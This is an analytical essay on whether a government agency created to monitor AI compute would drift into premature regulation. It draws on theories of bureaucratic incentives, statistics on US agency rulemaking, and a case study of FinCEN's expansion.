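# Regulatory mission creep and the design of an AI compute-monitoring agency

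## What a monitoring agency is and why some expect it to become a regulator

A compute-monitoring agency is a public body that tracks the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It collects and analyses information on who owns or rents large numbers of AI chips, where the chips are and how much work they do, and reports it to the government or the public. In its pure form, it is an information-gathering agency whose legal job is limited to this work. It can make firms report information but has no other power over how they behave.

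Some people who want governments to have this information also worry about the agency that would gather it. They expect it to start by counting chips and end up writing and enforcing rules before its information justifies them. Others fear that the agency would see a danger growing but have no power to act on it, so anyone drafting a bill has to guard against both outcomes.

### What compute is and why governments can track it

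"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, is the most compute-intensive part of development. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are harder to monitor. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, while a chip has a limited processing speed and a physical location.

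Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute suits oversight. First, big training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. By an estimate they cite, there were only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Third, an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Fourth, very few companies make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

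A government can track the ownership and location of chips more easily than their use, because most AI development runs on chips that developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those companies know how much each customer uses, because they bill for it. Network traffic also helps distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users), which needs a constant internet connection. If cloud companies had to report this information, a government would know roughly who is training a large model, where, and with how much compute. The United States had reporting duties of this kind under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report the location and total power of large computing clusters, to notify the government before the largest training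 runs, and to share the results of safety tests.

Compute figures do not directly measure what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues defend compute as a good high-level proxy for risk in general-purpose frontier models, but concede that it works less well for some narrow systems. Technical change could make it less reliable still. In late 2024 the newsletter Import AI (2024) reported that the start-up Prime Intellect had trained a model of 10 billion parameters by pooling computers in different countries. The model was small by frontier standards, but a register of large data centres would miss this kind of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines another weakness, which is that current rules rely on pretraining, the first big stage of training, and would become less effective if progress came from elsewhere. These gaps affect how far a monitoring agency's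 work might spread, because an agency whose figures stop tracking risk has a legitimate reason to ask for more intrusive ones.

### The ladder of powers

The powers that a legislature can give an agency form a rough ladder, from the mildest to the most coercive.

| Power | What the agency may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Require firms to hand over stated facts | Reports on computing clusters under the 2023 US order |
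| Publish | Release the facts, or its analysis of them | The public database of adverse events at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Recommend | Give advice that firms and lawmakers are free to ignore | Safety recommendations after US air crashes |
| Make rules | Write general requirements that bind firms as law does | FDA standards for testing and reporting |
| License | Forbid an activity until it grants permission | Commercial nuclear reactors |
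| Punish | Fine offenders, withdraw licences or seek prosecution | Up to five years in prison for wilfully failing to register as a foreign agent |

The sharpest legal difference is between recommending and making rules. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains that US agencies must publish draft rules, take comments and face review by the courts, and that the resulting rules are binding. Voluntary guidance is not binding. Licensing goes further than rulemaking because it makes an activity illegal until the agency approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear safety requirements as ready templates for an AI licence, and warns that licensing may conflict with the First Amendment.

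In practice, registration and licensing overlap. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe registration as close to a box-ticking exercise that lets a government monitor an activity, whereas licensing involves serious review beforehand. Yet the US "registration" of pesticides includes a detailed weighing of costs and benefits before approval, so it is effectively a licence. All makers of medical devices register with the FDA, and those with higher-risk devices may then need approval before sale. Guha and colleagues also note a tendency to bundle registration with more punitive tools.

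A compute-monitoring agency collects information, and it can also publish and advise if the law lets it. It needs some power to penalise as well, since a reporting duty with no penalty for silence or lies is close to a request. Advocates of such an agency expect its information to support stronger forms of government intervention. Sastry and colleagues present visibility as one of three uses of compute, alongside steering who gets it and enforcing the law, and they point out that nobody can penalise a breach of safety rules without knowing that it happened. They disagree among themselves about which of these uses would be desirable. Still, a sceptic can predict that monitoring will lead to control without assuming that anyone has a hidden motive.

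### Three ways for an agency's work to grow

Mission creep is the gradual growth of an organisation's work beyond the purpose it was set up for. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created "fusion centres" to pool information about terrorism. Critics later objected that the centres were also sharing information about other crimes.

Bureaucratic drift is the gap between what the legislature intended and what the agency does with its powers. An agency can drift by enforcing the law less than the legislature intended. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database and sets penalties of thousands of dollars a day for posting late. Guha and colleagues cite an investigation that found almost 55% of a sample of trials in breach and officials avoiding punishing anyone.

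Legislated expansion happens when a later law gives an agency new powers. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred Americans. The following year Congress required drug makers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

A drafter can use tight wording to restrain an agency that stretches its own remit, and deadlines or reviews to expose one that neglects it, but cannot stop a later legislature from expanding the remit with another law. If most agencies grow through new laws, a narrow statute offers less protection than it seems to, and the growth may be what elected representatives wanted.

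### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case that a monitoring agency will turn into a premature regulator runs as follows.

1. A legislature creates an agency to watch the industry and report.
2. The agency's staff, budget and reputation come to depend on acting. A report that nothing needs doing wins little money and less credit.
3. The agency writes rules on thin evidence, under its old powers or under new ones that it has asked for. Some of these are premature rules: binding requirements adopted when waiting for obtainable information would have been expected to do more good than harm.
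4. The rules stay, even after better evidence shows that nobody needs them. The probability of this is the rules' stickiness.

The conclusion depends on every step. An agency with no incentive to act will keep issuing reports, and a premature rule that a government can easily withdraw does limited damage. If each of the last three steps has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a 34% chance. Models of bureaucratic behaviour bear on whether incentives shift as the second step assumes. Participants in the AI debate have said more about the separate question of how hard rules are to withdraw.

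### Who has argued it about AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Five years later, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that the misuses OpenAI had listed did occur, but they came later, involved much better systems and had less effect than he had expected. He suspects that the slow release spurred other groups to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. He concludes that policy based on an imagined future creates its own opponents. He also calls policy "a ratchet", because the power governments receive today is the least they will have later. He is therefore at odds with proposals to require licences for AI development and to create bureaucracies that put compliance barriers in front of deployment. As a warning, he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's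 "apparent chilling effect" on building reactors in the United States. He also doubts that such controls could be maintained, since he roughly estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen from about $50,000 to about $250.

Clark does not apply these concerns to monitoring. He remains confident in one recommendation from 2019, that governments should track what AI systems can do and how they spread through society, and he grants that significant regulation "may be necessary" if capabilities keep growing with scale. But a monitoring agency also has power, and if power only ever accumulates, this agency needs safeguards too. Clark also has little evidence for his concerns. He relies on one agency to show that power accumulates and one product launch to show backlash, and there is no way to know how many imitators an ordinary release would have drawn.

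Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed AI regulation with a friendly Senate committee. They argue that because AI has uses in every industry, an agency in charge of all of them would be "a shadow legislator". They also expect the agency to be captured, meaning that it would come to serve the firms it regulates, because companies that help to draft the first rules gain from raising their rivals' costs. Their passage on the "transparency trap" is the most relevant to a monitoring agency. They predict that lawmakers who cannot agree on a new agency will settle for mandatory disclosure and audits. But an audit of an algorithm, unlike an audit of accounts, has no single right answer, so a formal audit process gives opponents of AI several points at which to block the technology.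 An agency that only counts chips is less open to this objection, but it would face it if it began to judge whether models are fair or safe.

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn tells very short stories about an imagined AI and ML Safety Administration whose rules miss their target. In one, rules that everyone involved knows are out of date force a safety researcher to spend her time on a model's trouble with tattooed faces, while a capability that frightens her goes unexamined. In another, the agency refuses compute for a harmless experiment in interpretability (the study of how models work inside) but approves huge runs for defence contractors, whose requests fit its forms. One character remarks that outsiders expect such an agency to have goals, but it has procedures instead. 1a3orn presents the stories as archetypes and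 expects several of the patterns only if heavy regulation passes. The imagined agency has approval powers throughout, so the stories illustrate how bad rules might last but don't show how a monitoring agency would come to write them.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues against government involvement more broadly. He writes that governments have strong incentives to be short-sighted, to compete militarily and to favour small, well-organised groups, and that they bend successful advocacy to those ends. His main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a victory for the environmental movement that he says now hinders wind and solar farms while oil and gas enjoy exemptions. The example is relevant to a monitoring agency because the Act is mainly an information law. It requires federal agencies to study and publish a project's environmental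 effects before approving it, but doesn't prescribe a particular decision. However, much of the Act's effect came from lawsuits over whether the studies were good enough, rather than from an agency seeking more powers.

None of the four sources cites a case of a body that began with only reporting duties and became a regulator too early. They mainly criticize licensing, approval and government control.

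### The replies at the time

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered in the comments under Tabarrok's post that advocates of regulation already know how often it goes wrong, but favour trying it because they think leaving very advanced AI unregulated is more dangerous. He compared it to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He wanted targeted measures, not more regulation in general. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals and limits. Tabarrok replied that specific powers get repurposed too, and that the fear that wins support for them also builds support for other, worse policies. If he is right, the objection applies to a monitoring agency as much as to a licensing one.

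Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for looking no further than the next election would trust firms that look no further than the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that an asset's price reflects its future, so a retiring farmer who exhausts the soil gets less for the farm. That argument covers harms that lower the company's value but not harms that fall on everyone else, and Tabarrok himself accepts that firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways. Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the compute paper by Sastry and colleagues, partly agreed with Tabarrok, saying he had seen little writing from people worried about extinction on how captured regulation could make matters worse.

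Some in Washington also argued against waiting for firm evidence, on the view that regulators would then act too late. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said that Congress had failed on social media and had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". The essay calls for an agency focused on AI and agile enough to keep up with it.

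Several academics take positions in between. Guha and colleagues advise against a new super-agency and want policymakers to begin by closing gaps in what the government knows, for instance through adverse-event reports. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, find that simple approval regulation suits frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. They stress learning and experimentation as regulation develops. The legal institute LawAI promotes "radical optionality", which likewise seeks to keep options open.

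### Four questions for any agency's history

Writers on AI supply so few cases that the claim has to be tested against the records of other agencies. Asking the same four questions about each agency makes the records comparable.

1. What powers did the body start with? An agency that could write rules from its first day is no evidence that watchers turn into regulators.
2. Who added the next power? The agency may have reinterpreted its old law, or a legislature, a president or a court may have changed what it could do. Only the agency's own reinterpretation is something that a tighter remit could have prevented.
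3. What evidence existed then? A rule that rested on good evidence was not premature, however much the agency grew by adopting it.
4. Had a disaster just happened? If so, public anger may explain the new power better than the agency's ambitions do, and lawmakers might have acted even if no agency had been watching.

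## Working out what pushes an agency from collecting facts to writing rules

The argument that a monitoring agency will expand its mission assumes that officials hired to count chips will come to want to write rules. Economists and political scientists have proposed four reasons they might: larger budgets, staff who believe in regulation, blame that falls unevenly, and legislatures that lose control of their agencies. Most of this work concerns agencies that already provide services or write rules, so its predictions change for an agency that can only collect and report information.

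### Larger budgets

The best-known theory of why agencies grow is in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968). Niskanen assumes that the head of an agency seeks the largest possible budget, because pay, power and reputation all rise with it. The ability to change things rises too, so a public-spirited official wants a large budget as much as a selfish one does. He also assumes that an agency offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject, whereas a firm sells its output by the unit.

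Suppose an agency inspects data centres, and Q inspections a year are worth 20Q − Q² to the public and cost 12Q. The fourth inspection adds 13 to the total value, which is more than its cost of 12, but the fifth adds only 11. The best number is therefore four, which are worth 64, cost 48 and leave the public 16 better off. Niskanen's agency keeps expanding for as long as the whole programme is worth at least what it costs. It stops at eight inspections, where 20Q − Q² and 12Q both equal 96. The public then gets no net benefit from the programme, even though the agency wastes no money on any single inspection.

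In the model, an agency also has a reason to promote its work. If public worry raises the value of inspections to 22Q − Q², the best number of inspections rises by one, to five, but the number the agency chooses rises by two, to ten. Niskanen therefore expects officials to spend a significant part of their time on promotion. A monitoring agency is well placed to do this because its reports about danger can also increase support for more monitoring.

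But the model overpredicts growth in the work that the agency already does. A budget-seeking monitor would want more inspections, analysts and reports, but it would want rules only if they brought in money, for instance to pay for enforcement staff. Writing a rule can cost an agency little, because the firms that have to obey it bear most of the cost.

Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, doubted that officials want large budgets. In the "bureau-shaping" model of his 1991 book *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*, senior officials prefer a small, elite agency that is close to the centre of power and does interesting work. A large budget brings staff to manage and things that can go wrong. Its benefits are also spread across the whole agency, so an official who fights for it does a lot of work for a small share of the reward. Dunleavy expects senior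 officials to keep the policy work and hand routine tasks to contractors or other public bodies. On this view, the heads of a compute-monitoring agency would rather brief ministers than run a licensing office, though they might still enjoy designing rules for somebody else to enforce.

Other critics accept that officials want money but doubt that they can get it so easily. Bendor and Moe (1985), in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, object that Niskanen's legislature is passive and that his model has no separate role for interest groups. Miller and Moe also argue that budgets depend on how the agency and the legislature interact, so a model of the agency alone cannot explain them. In the example above, a legislature that found out what an inspection costs could refuse to pay for more than four.

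Evidence that officials gain personally from larger budgets is thin. Niskanen offered only his observation that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their budgets. The salary part of his theory fits the US civil service poorly. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) point out that civil-service rules equalise pay within each job grade, and that explicit financial incentives arrived late and on a limited scale. But a growing agency creates more senior posts, and people compete for them.

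That competition may push officials towards rules more directly than the budget does. Jones-Young (2019) argues in *Reading Between the Lines* that officials win promotion by showing that they can get difficult things done. Getting a rule through the long legal procedure is difficult, so it looks impressive on a CV whether or not the rule does any good. Staff who cannot write rules have to impress in other ways, perhaps with a major report or a new database. The career motive would therefore speed up rule-writing at an agency that already has the power to write rules, but would give staff elsewhere only an indirect reason to seek that power.

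### Staff who want more regulation

People choose where to work partly by what they care about, so an environmental agency attracts environmentalists. *Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State* (Topel, 2023) builds a model on this. In the model, activists who want more regulation join the agency whose mission they share and write rules that go further than the public interest requires. Firms can challenge the rules in court, and the president and Congress can push back. Everyone knows about the bias and tries to limit it, but the agency still gains from it, and on average there is too much regulation.

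Topel finds that the excess is largest where oversight is weak and where the underlying problem does the least harm. The second finding may seem odd. A plausible reading is that a severe problem justifies strict rules anyway, which leaves activists little room to overshoot. He recommends stronger oversight and more precise statutes, because vague ones encourage judges to defer to the agency's own reading of its powers. (The US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring in this way in 2024.)

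A compute-monitoring agency would probably attract people who think advanced AI is dangerous, since people with the same skills who are less worried can earn more at an AI company. Their bias would matter most if AI turned out to be fairly safe. The activists Topel describes already have the power to make rules, but if the agency's staff lacked that power, their bias would affect what the agency measures, how it words its findings and what it recommends. Courts would constrain this less than they constrain rules, since a company has little to sue over in a report that isn't binding. But a slanted report does less damage than a bad rule, at least until lawmakers act on it.

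Jones-Young provides some evidence of how often staff act on their own initiative. He looked for who had prompted each of the 162 regulations that the US Federal Railroad Administration issued between 1980 and 2015. No statute had ordered 42.9% of the changes in the regulatory text. Of these discretionary changes, Congress had asked for 28.4% in some less formal way, executive orders prompted 10.9%, and petitions from railway interest groups prompted between 8.5% and 28.6%. Between 25.3% and 45.5% had no visible outside prompt. Multiplying that range by 42.9% suggests that staff may have started roughly 11% to 20% of all the changes.

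Jones-Young treats the top of his range as an upper bound, because a phone call from a lobbyist or a conversation with a political appointee doesn't appear in the published record. The figures also don't show whether the rules were bad, since railway inspectors may have noticed hazards that Congress had not. Still, most changes at this agency came from outside, and the agency held rule-making power throughout.

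Courts restrain an agency only imperfectly, even where they can review its rules. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model a reviewer, such as a court or the White House office that vets major regulations, that can block a rule but cannot write one. The agency can improve a rule through work the reviewer sees, such as compiling a detailed record, or work the reviewer cannot judge well, such as getting the science right. In the model, the agency puts too much effort into the visible work and too little into the rest. Rules improve overall, but the agency never issues some rules that everyone would have welcomed, because getting them past the reviewer takes too much effort.

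Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the main problem is laziness, a reviewer with a veto who is more sceptical of regulation than the public makes the agency work harder, and the public gains as long as the agency does not give up. If the main problem is that the agency's goals differ from the public's, a veto helps only when it deters the agency from regulating at all, so either abolishing the review or banning the regulation does at least as well. Someone who worries mainly about activist staff therefore has a reason to withhold rule-making power altogether instead of granting it and relying on judges.

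### Unequal blame

A disaster has identifiable victims and leads to hearings, while the benefits that a rule prevents are hard to see because they never happen. An official who might take the blame for a disaster therefore has a reason to be more cautious than the public would want.

Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose a rule would make the public lose benefits worth 10 and would prevent a disaster that does 100 in harm. The rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 10%. Now suppose that, on the same scale, the official would lose 50 from being blamed for the disaster but only 0.5 from complaints about the lost benefits. The official will want the rule whenever the chance is above 1%. If the true risk is between 1% and 10%, the official favours a rule that leaves the public worse off.

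The FDA is the usual example, because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to find than the patients who died waiting for a good one. Bendor and Moe assume a similar imbalance in their computer model of an agency that enforces consumer protection. In the model, legislators harass the agency if it receives more money and then enforces less, but they cannot harass it for enforcing too much. Businesses hurt by enforcement have to influence the agency through elections and its budget instead.

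The losses from over-regulation may be easier to see in AI than in medicine. A patient whom an unapproved drug might have saved usually never finds out, but a company that has to delay a model knows what the delay costs and can afford lobbyists to tell Congress. Users who never get the product and would-be founders whose start-ups never form are less likely to complain.

An agency without rule-making power also differs from the FDA in that nobody can reasonably blame it for failing to ban something, though people will blame it for failing to raise the alarm. Its safest course is to warn early and often, because any blame for inaction then falls on the legislature. Its officials may even prefer not to have the power to act, because people would then blame them for not using it. Unequal blame would lead a monitoring agency to exaggerate risks, and after an accident, lawmakers who had ignored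 its warnings would be under pressure to legislate.

### Weak control by the legislature

None of these motives would matter much if the legislature could make an agency do exactly what it wanted. In the late 1980s, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that Congress has more control than it appears to, because it writes the procedures agencies must follow and designs them to produce roughly the decisions that the lawmakers who passed the statute would want. When an agency has to publish a draft rule and take comments, for example, affected groups have time to complain to Congress before the rule takes effect. Congress can rely on these complaints as a fire alarm instead of watching the agency all the time.

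Jones-Young doubts that public comments always alert Congress. When several rules attract many comments at once, Congress may not notice one more rule. He also cites research showing that agencies lengthen or shorten the comment period when it suits them.

Yackee and Yackee, in *From Legislation to Regulation*, tested how much control Congress has over agencies by checking whether they regulate when Congress tells them to. They found 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave new rule-making power to the US Department of the Interior, whose agencies deal with matters as varied as mining, wildlife and national parks. They then searched for rules proposed by the end of 1990 that cited each statute as their authority.

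| Wording of the statute | Statutes | Led to at least one final rule |
|---|---|---|
| The department "shall" make rules | 72 | 63% |
| The department "may" make rules | 318 | 36% |
| All | 390 | 41% |

The department thus failed to act on more than a third of direct orders. Some of its rules might have appeared after the study ended, but the figures hardly changed when Yackee and Yackee looked only at statutes passed by 1980, which gave the department at least ten years to propose a rule. In their simplest model, which holds other differences between the statutes constant, the chance of a rule is 56% for an order and 38% for a permission. A deadline raised the chance by about 22 percentage points in one of their models, but only 27 of the statutes had a deadline and the result was borderline statistically significant.

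These results show that control is weak, but that the department mostly erred by doing too little. It left nearly two-thirds of its optional powers unused, which would not have happened if every agency seized all the power it could. However, the study covers only one department and counts a statute as used after a single rule, whatever the rule says. It also starts from powers that Congress granted, so it could not detect an agency that stretched an old statute to cover something new. The railway figures are compatible with the study, since an agency may ignore most of its optional powers and use a few heavily.

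A clause saying that a compute-monitoring agency "may" issue rules gives it real power, since about one in three such statutes at the Interior Department led to a rule. Even a clause saying that the agency "shall" issue rules once some danger appears might produce none.

Officials may also dislike weak control more than one would expect. *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (Gailmard, 2001) presents a model in which the freedom a legislature grants officials depends on how easily they can disobey it, and the officials want disobedience to be difficult. The head of a monitoring agency might therefore welcome a tightly worded statute, and could later use a good record under it to argue for more power.

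### Forces that hold agencies back

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who studied many US agencies, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value autonomy more than growth. They may refuse a new task, even one that comes with money, because it may bring rivals, critics and conflicting demands. Lee, in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, cites Wilson's observation that agencies resist tasks that clash with their dominant culture. His example of a regulator's reluctance is how a chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, reacted to the job of enforcing a law against bribing foreign officials.

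A compute-monitoring agency could develop a culture of this kind. Statisticians and engineers who are proud of accurate figures may see rule-writing as a threat to that accuracy, because companies become more guarded with a body that can use their answers to restrict them. But Lee regards sticking to a core mission as a risk in itself. An agency that neglects its other duties leaves gaps, which can end in a crisis. If a legislature gives one agency both monitoring and rule-making, one of the jobs may suffer. If it splits them between agencies, it must pay for coordination and perhaps for duplicated work.

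Slow procedure is another obstacle. Yackee and Yackee's earlier research found little sign of the "ossified" rule-making that many US lawyers blame on comments, economic analysis and lawsuits. When a statute led Interior to propose rules, the median wait for the first was 19 months, and about 80% of all the department's proposals became final. Procedure therefore slowed the department but seldom stopped it once it had proposed a rule. A 19-month wait would matter more in AI, where systems could change a great deal before the proposal appeared. Repealing a rule requires the same procedure, which makes rules harder to remove as well as slower to make.

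A captured agency may leave the companies it favours alone, but it may also write rules they want. The petitions from railway groups show that a regulated industry does ask for rules. A monitoring agency is particularly vulnerable to capture because it gets most of its facts from the companies it watches. Tai (2025) notes research on the difficulty agencies can have getting information from firms, and on the need to give officials an incentive to gather it well. An agency that depends on the goodwill of a few cloud providers may avoid asking them awkward questions. Legal power to demand answers reduces that dependence, though staff would still need enough expertise to recognise a misleading answer.

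### Why an agency without powers may lack experts

Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* raises a harder problem for anyone who wants a purely information-gathering agency. It examines why officials would make the effort to become experts. In their model, some officials are "zealots", who care about the policy their work produces, and the rest are "slackers", who care only about material rewards. Later in their careers, both could earn more elsewhere. Learning the job takes effort, and much of the knowledge, such as how the agency's records work, is worth little to another employer.

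The legislature in the model cannot pay extra for expertise. It can offer only discretion, a range of policies from which the official may choose. Suppose the legislature's favourite outcome is 0 and the zealot's is 1. Suppose also that events will push the outcome up or down by 3, with equal probability, and that only an expert can tell in advance which it will be.

- With no discretion, the outcome is 3 or −3 whatever the official knows. Learning the job changes nothing, so nobody does it.
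- With freedom to move policy by up to 4 in either direction, an expert zealot can bring the outcome to exactly 1 every time. The zealot is delighted, and the legislature is 1 away from what it wanted instead of 3.

A slacker does not care about the outcome in either case and leaves for better pay. A zealot stays if the gain in influence outweighs the lost salary and the effort of learning. Job security makes staying more likely, because a longer career gives the zealot more time to benefit from that effort.

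Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature has only two options. Under a "regime of clerkship", officials have no discretion, learn nothing specific to the job and soon leave. Under "politicised competence", zealots stay, become experts and bend policy towards their own views. The model has no neutral experts who faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes. The legislature may reasonably choose clerks if the subject is simple or the officials' views differ greatly from its own.

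In the model, a legislature that chooses politicised competence knowingly gives experienced experts at least as much discretion as newcomers. Growth in an agency's powers as its staff learn more might therefore result from a sensible bargain, in which the legislature accepts some bias in return for competence.

A compute-monitoring agency exists because the subject is uncertain, which is when expertise is most valuable. But according to the model, an agency with no say over policy will end up with clerks. Its reports would be poor, and the legislature would have to decide on rules without good evidence. Giving the agency rule-making power would attract experts, but they would be the activists whom Topel describes.

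The argument applies only to skills that are specific to the job. The agency could hire engineers who already understand AI chips and large training runs, but AI companies pay well for that knowledge, so the agency would have to compete with them to keep its staff. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude that an agency needs quite different pay and promotion policies depending on whether its staff's expertise has value in the private sector. Even experienced hires would have to learn on the job what is normal in each company's confidential reports, and Gailmard and Patty's results hold as long as some of the useful knowledge is job-specific.

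Staff who cannot set policy may still decide what to investigate, publish and recommend, and a zealot may find that influence worth staying for. *Slackers and Zealots* does not model this, because its officials can affect the outcome only by choosing the policy.

*Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* compares experts who make decisions with experts who only advise, when the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with the power to decide learns what is best from his own point of view and acts on it. If he can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on such self-serving research. Under some conditions, this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both of them. An advisory agency might therefore study better questions than one with the power to decide, provided the legislature can tell when advice is slanted.

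Olofsgård and Luma point out in *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government* that the choice between advice and authority would hardly matter if a government could give the agency exactly its own goals. In *Giving Advice Versus Making Decisions*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) describe an arrangement between the two, in which the legislature or other principal delegates part of its authority and keeps the rest to use after seeing what the agency does. The principal delegates more as its preferences and the agency's move apart, which is the opposite of what one might expect. With partial delegation, a compute-monitoring agency could, for instance, decide which data centres to inspect while leaving every restriction on training to the legislature.

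### Which forces reach a small technical body

Budget growth is a weak explanation for why an agency of a hundred or so specialists, with a duty to report but no power to write rules, would turn into a regulator. Its leaders might well ask for more analysts and data, but they would already have the kind of small, expert organisation that officials prefer in Dunleavy's account. The career rewards for completing a rule and the delays of rule-making procedure would not matter until somebody gave the agency the power to make rules.

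Who the agency hires matters much more. In a staff of a hundred, a few committed people can set the tone of every report, and low government pay makes applicants more likely to be committed. Staff would also be blamed more for failing to give a needed warning than for giving an unnecessary one, which would push them in the same direction. These pressures don't give the agency any new legal power, but they could make its reports more alarming than the evidence justifies, and lawmakers without their own experts would find that hard to notice.

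Such an agency is therefore more likely to become a regulator through new laws that expand its powers than by reinterpreting its own statute. Since a tight statute cannot prevent later laws, the legislature also needs a way to check the agency's findings, such as outside reviewers with access to the same data.

Having too little expertise is at least as serious a danger for a compute-monitoring agency. The agency is small enough that a few resignations could leave it unable to understand what companies report, and AI companies are the most likely to hire the people who leave. Removing all discretion in order to prevent mission creep makes those resignations more likely. Freedom to choose what to investigate and publish gives experts a reason to stay without letting them impose requirements on anyone.

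## Checking the claim against agencies that gained powers

US history offers a test of the claim that a monitoring agency is more likely to gain powers from new laws than by interpreting an old one more broadly. In four cases, involving bank reports, large companies, food and drugs, and hobby drones, the federal government began by collecting information and ended up regulating. Because powers grew in all four, these cases can show how expansion happens but not how often.

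### FinCEN and the bank reports

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, is the closest match to a compute-monitoring agency, because it collects reports that companies must file about their customers. The Treasury order that founded it, *Establishment of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (1990), describes an intelligence network to help investigators catch money launderers. FinCEN was to pool data from across government, identify suspects, study trends and advise the Treasury. It could tell other agencies that a bank seemed to be breaking the reporting rules, but it could not write those rules or fine anyone.

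The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury demand reports from banks, and in 1972 the Treasury required them to report cash transactions above $10,000. A separate Treasury office administered these rules until May 1994, when an assistant secretary transferred that work to FinCEN by memorandum. FinCEN had become a regulator within four years of its creation, without a new law. But banks faced no new restrictions as a result, because the Treasury had only moved existing powers between offices. It could do this easily because it had created FinCEN by its own order. If Congress had created FinCEN by statute and barred it from making rules, the Treasury would have had to ask Congress first.

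In September 1994 Congress gave FinCEN more work by passing a law that authorised or required several new regulations. FinCEN missed all three of the law's deadlines, according to *Money Laundering* (Rabkin, 1998), testimony from Congress's audit office. Its staff hardly grew, from 156 in 1992 to 162 in 1997, and it produced fewer analyses for investigators. Penalty cases took an average of three years to close, up from less than two before 1992.

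Spencer Bachus, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing FinCEN, called this "a classic case of 'mission creep'" at a hearing published as *The Operation of the Department of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, 1998). He was complaining about unfinished work, not too many rules. FinCEN had completed four of the nine initiatives in the 1994 law and had not begun two, and he thought the delays were helping drug cartels. Niskanen's theory of budget-seeking officials fits this case badly, because the agency took on a much larger mission with almost no extra staff. Part of the harm was to its original job of supplying information.

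Congress granted most of the later powers. In 1992 it authorised the Treasury to make banks report suspicious activity as well as large cash payments, a step that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers perhaps the most consequential change to the 1970 law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act made FinCEN a bureau with its own statute and let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the US financial system. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 institutions and other filers sent it 21.5 million reports on cash and 4.8 million on suspicious activity in that fiscal year. FinCEN also imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

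### How the $10,000 threshold tightened

In 1972, $10,000 was close to a year's income for a typical American family. The Treasury has never adjusted this reporting threshold for inflation. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. The threshold has fallen by about 86% in real terms without anyone deciding to lower it. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

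Investigators leave most of the reports unread. GAO found that between 2014 and 2023 law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to open about 5.4% of the reports filed in that period, though some agencies also download the data and search it themselves. The reports also seldom start a case. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of new criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, in 2025 began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 9.2% began with a cash report, so cash reports started about 1% of new cases.

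The main argument for keeping the threshold low is that the reports are useful as supporting evidence. About two-thirds of the IRS's new investigations in 2025 had a main suspect who appeared in a cash report. The IRS also notes that the median amount in the reports its criminal investigators used was only about $12,000, so they would have lost most of that evidence with a threshold of $72,880. The Treasury would have to weigh that loss against the burden of tens of millions of unread forms. The low median does not show that small transactions are especially suspicious, however, because most cash reports concern fairly small sums.

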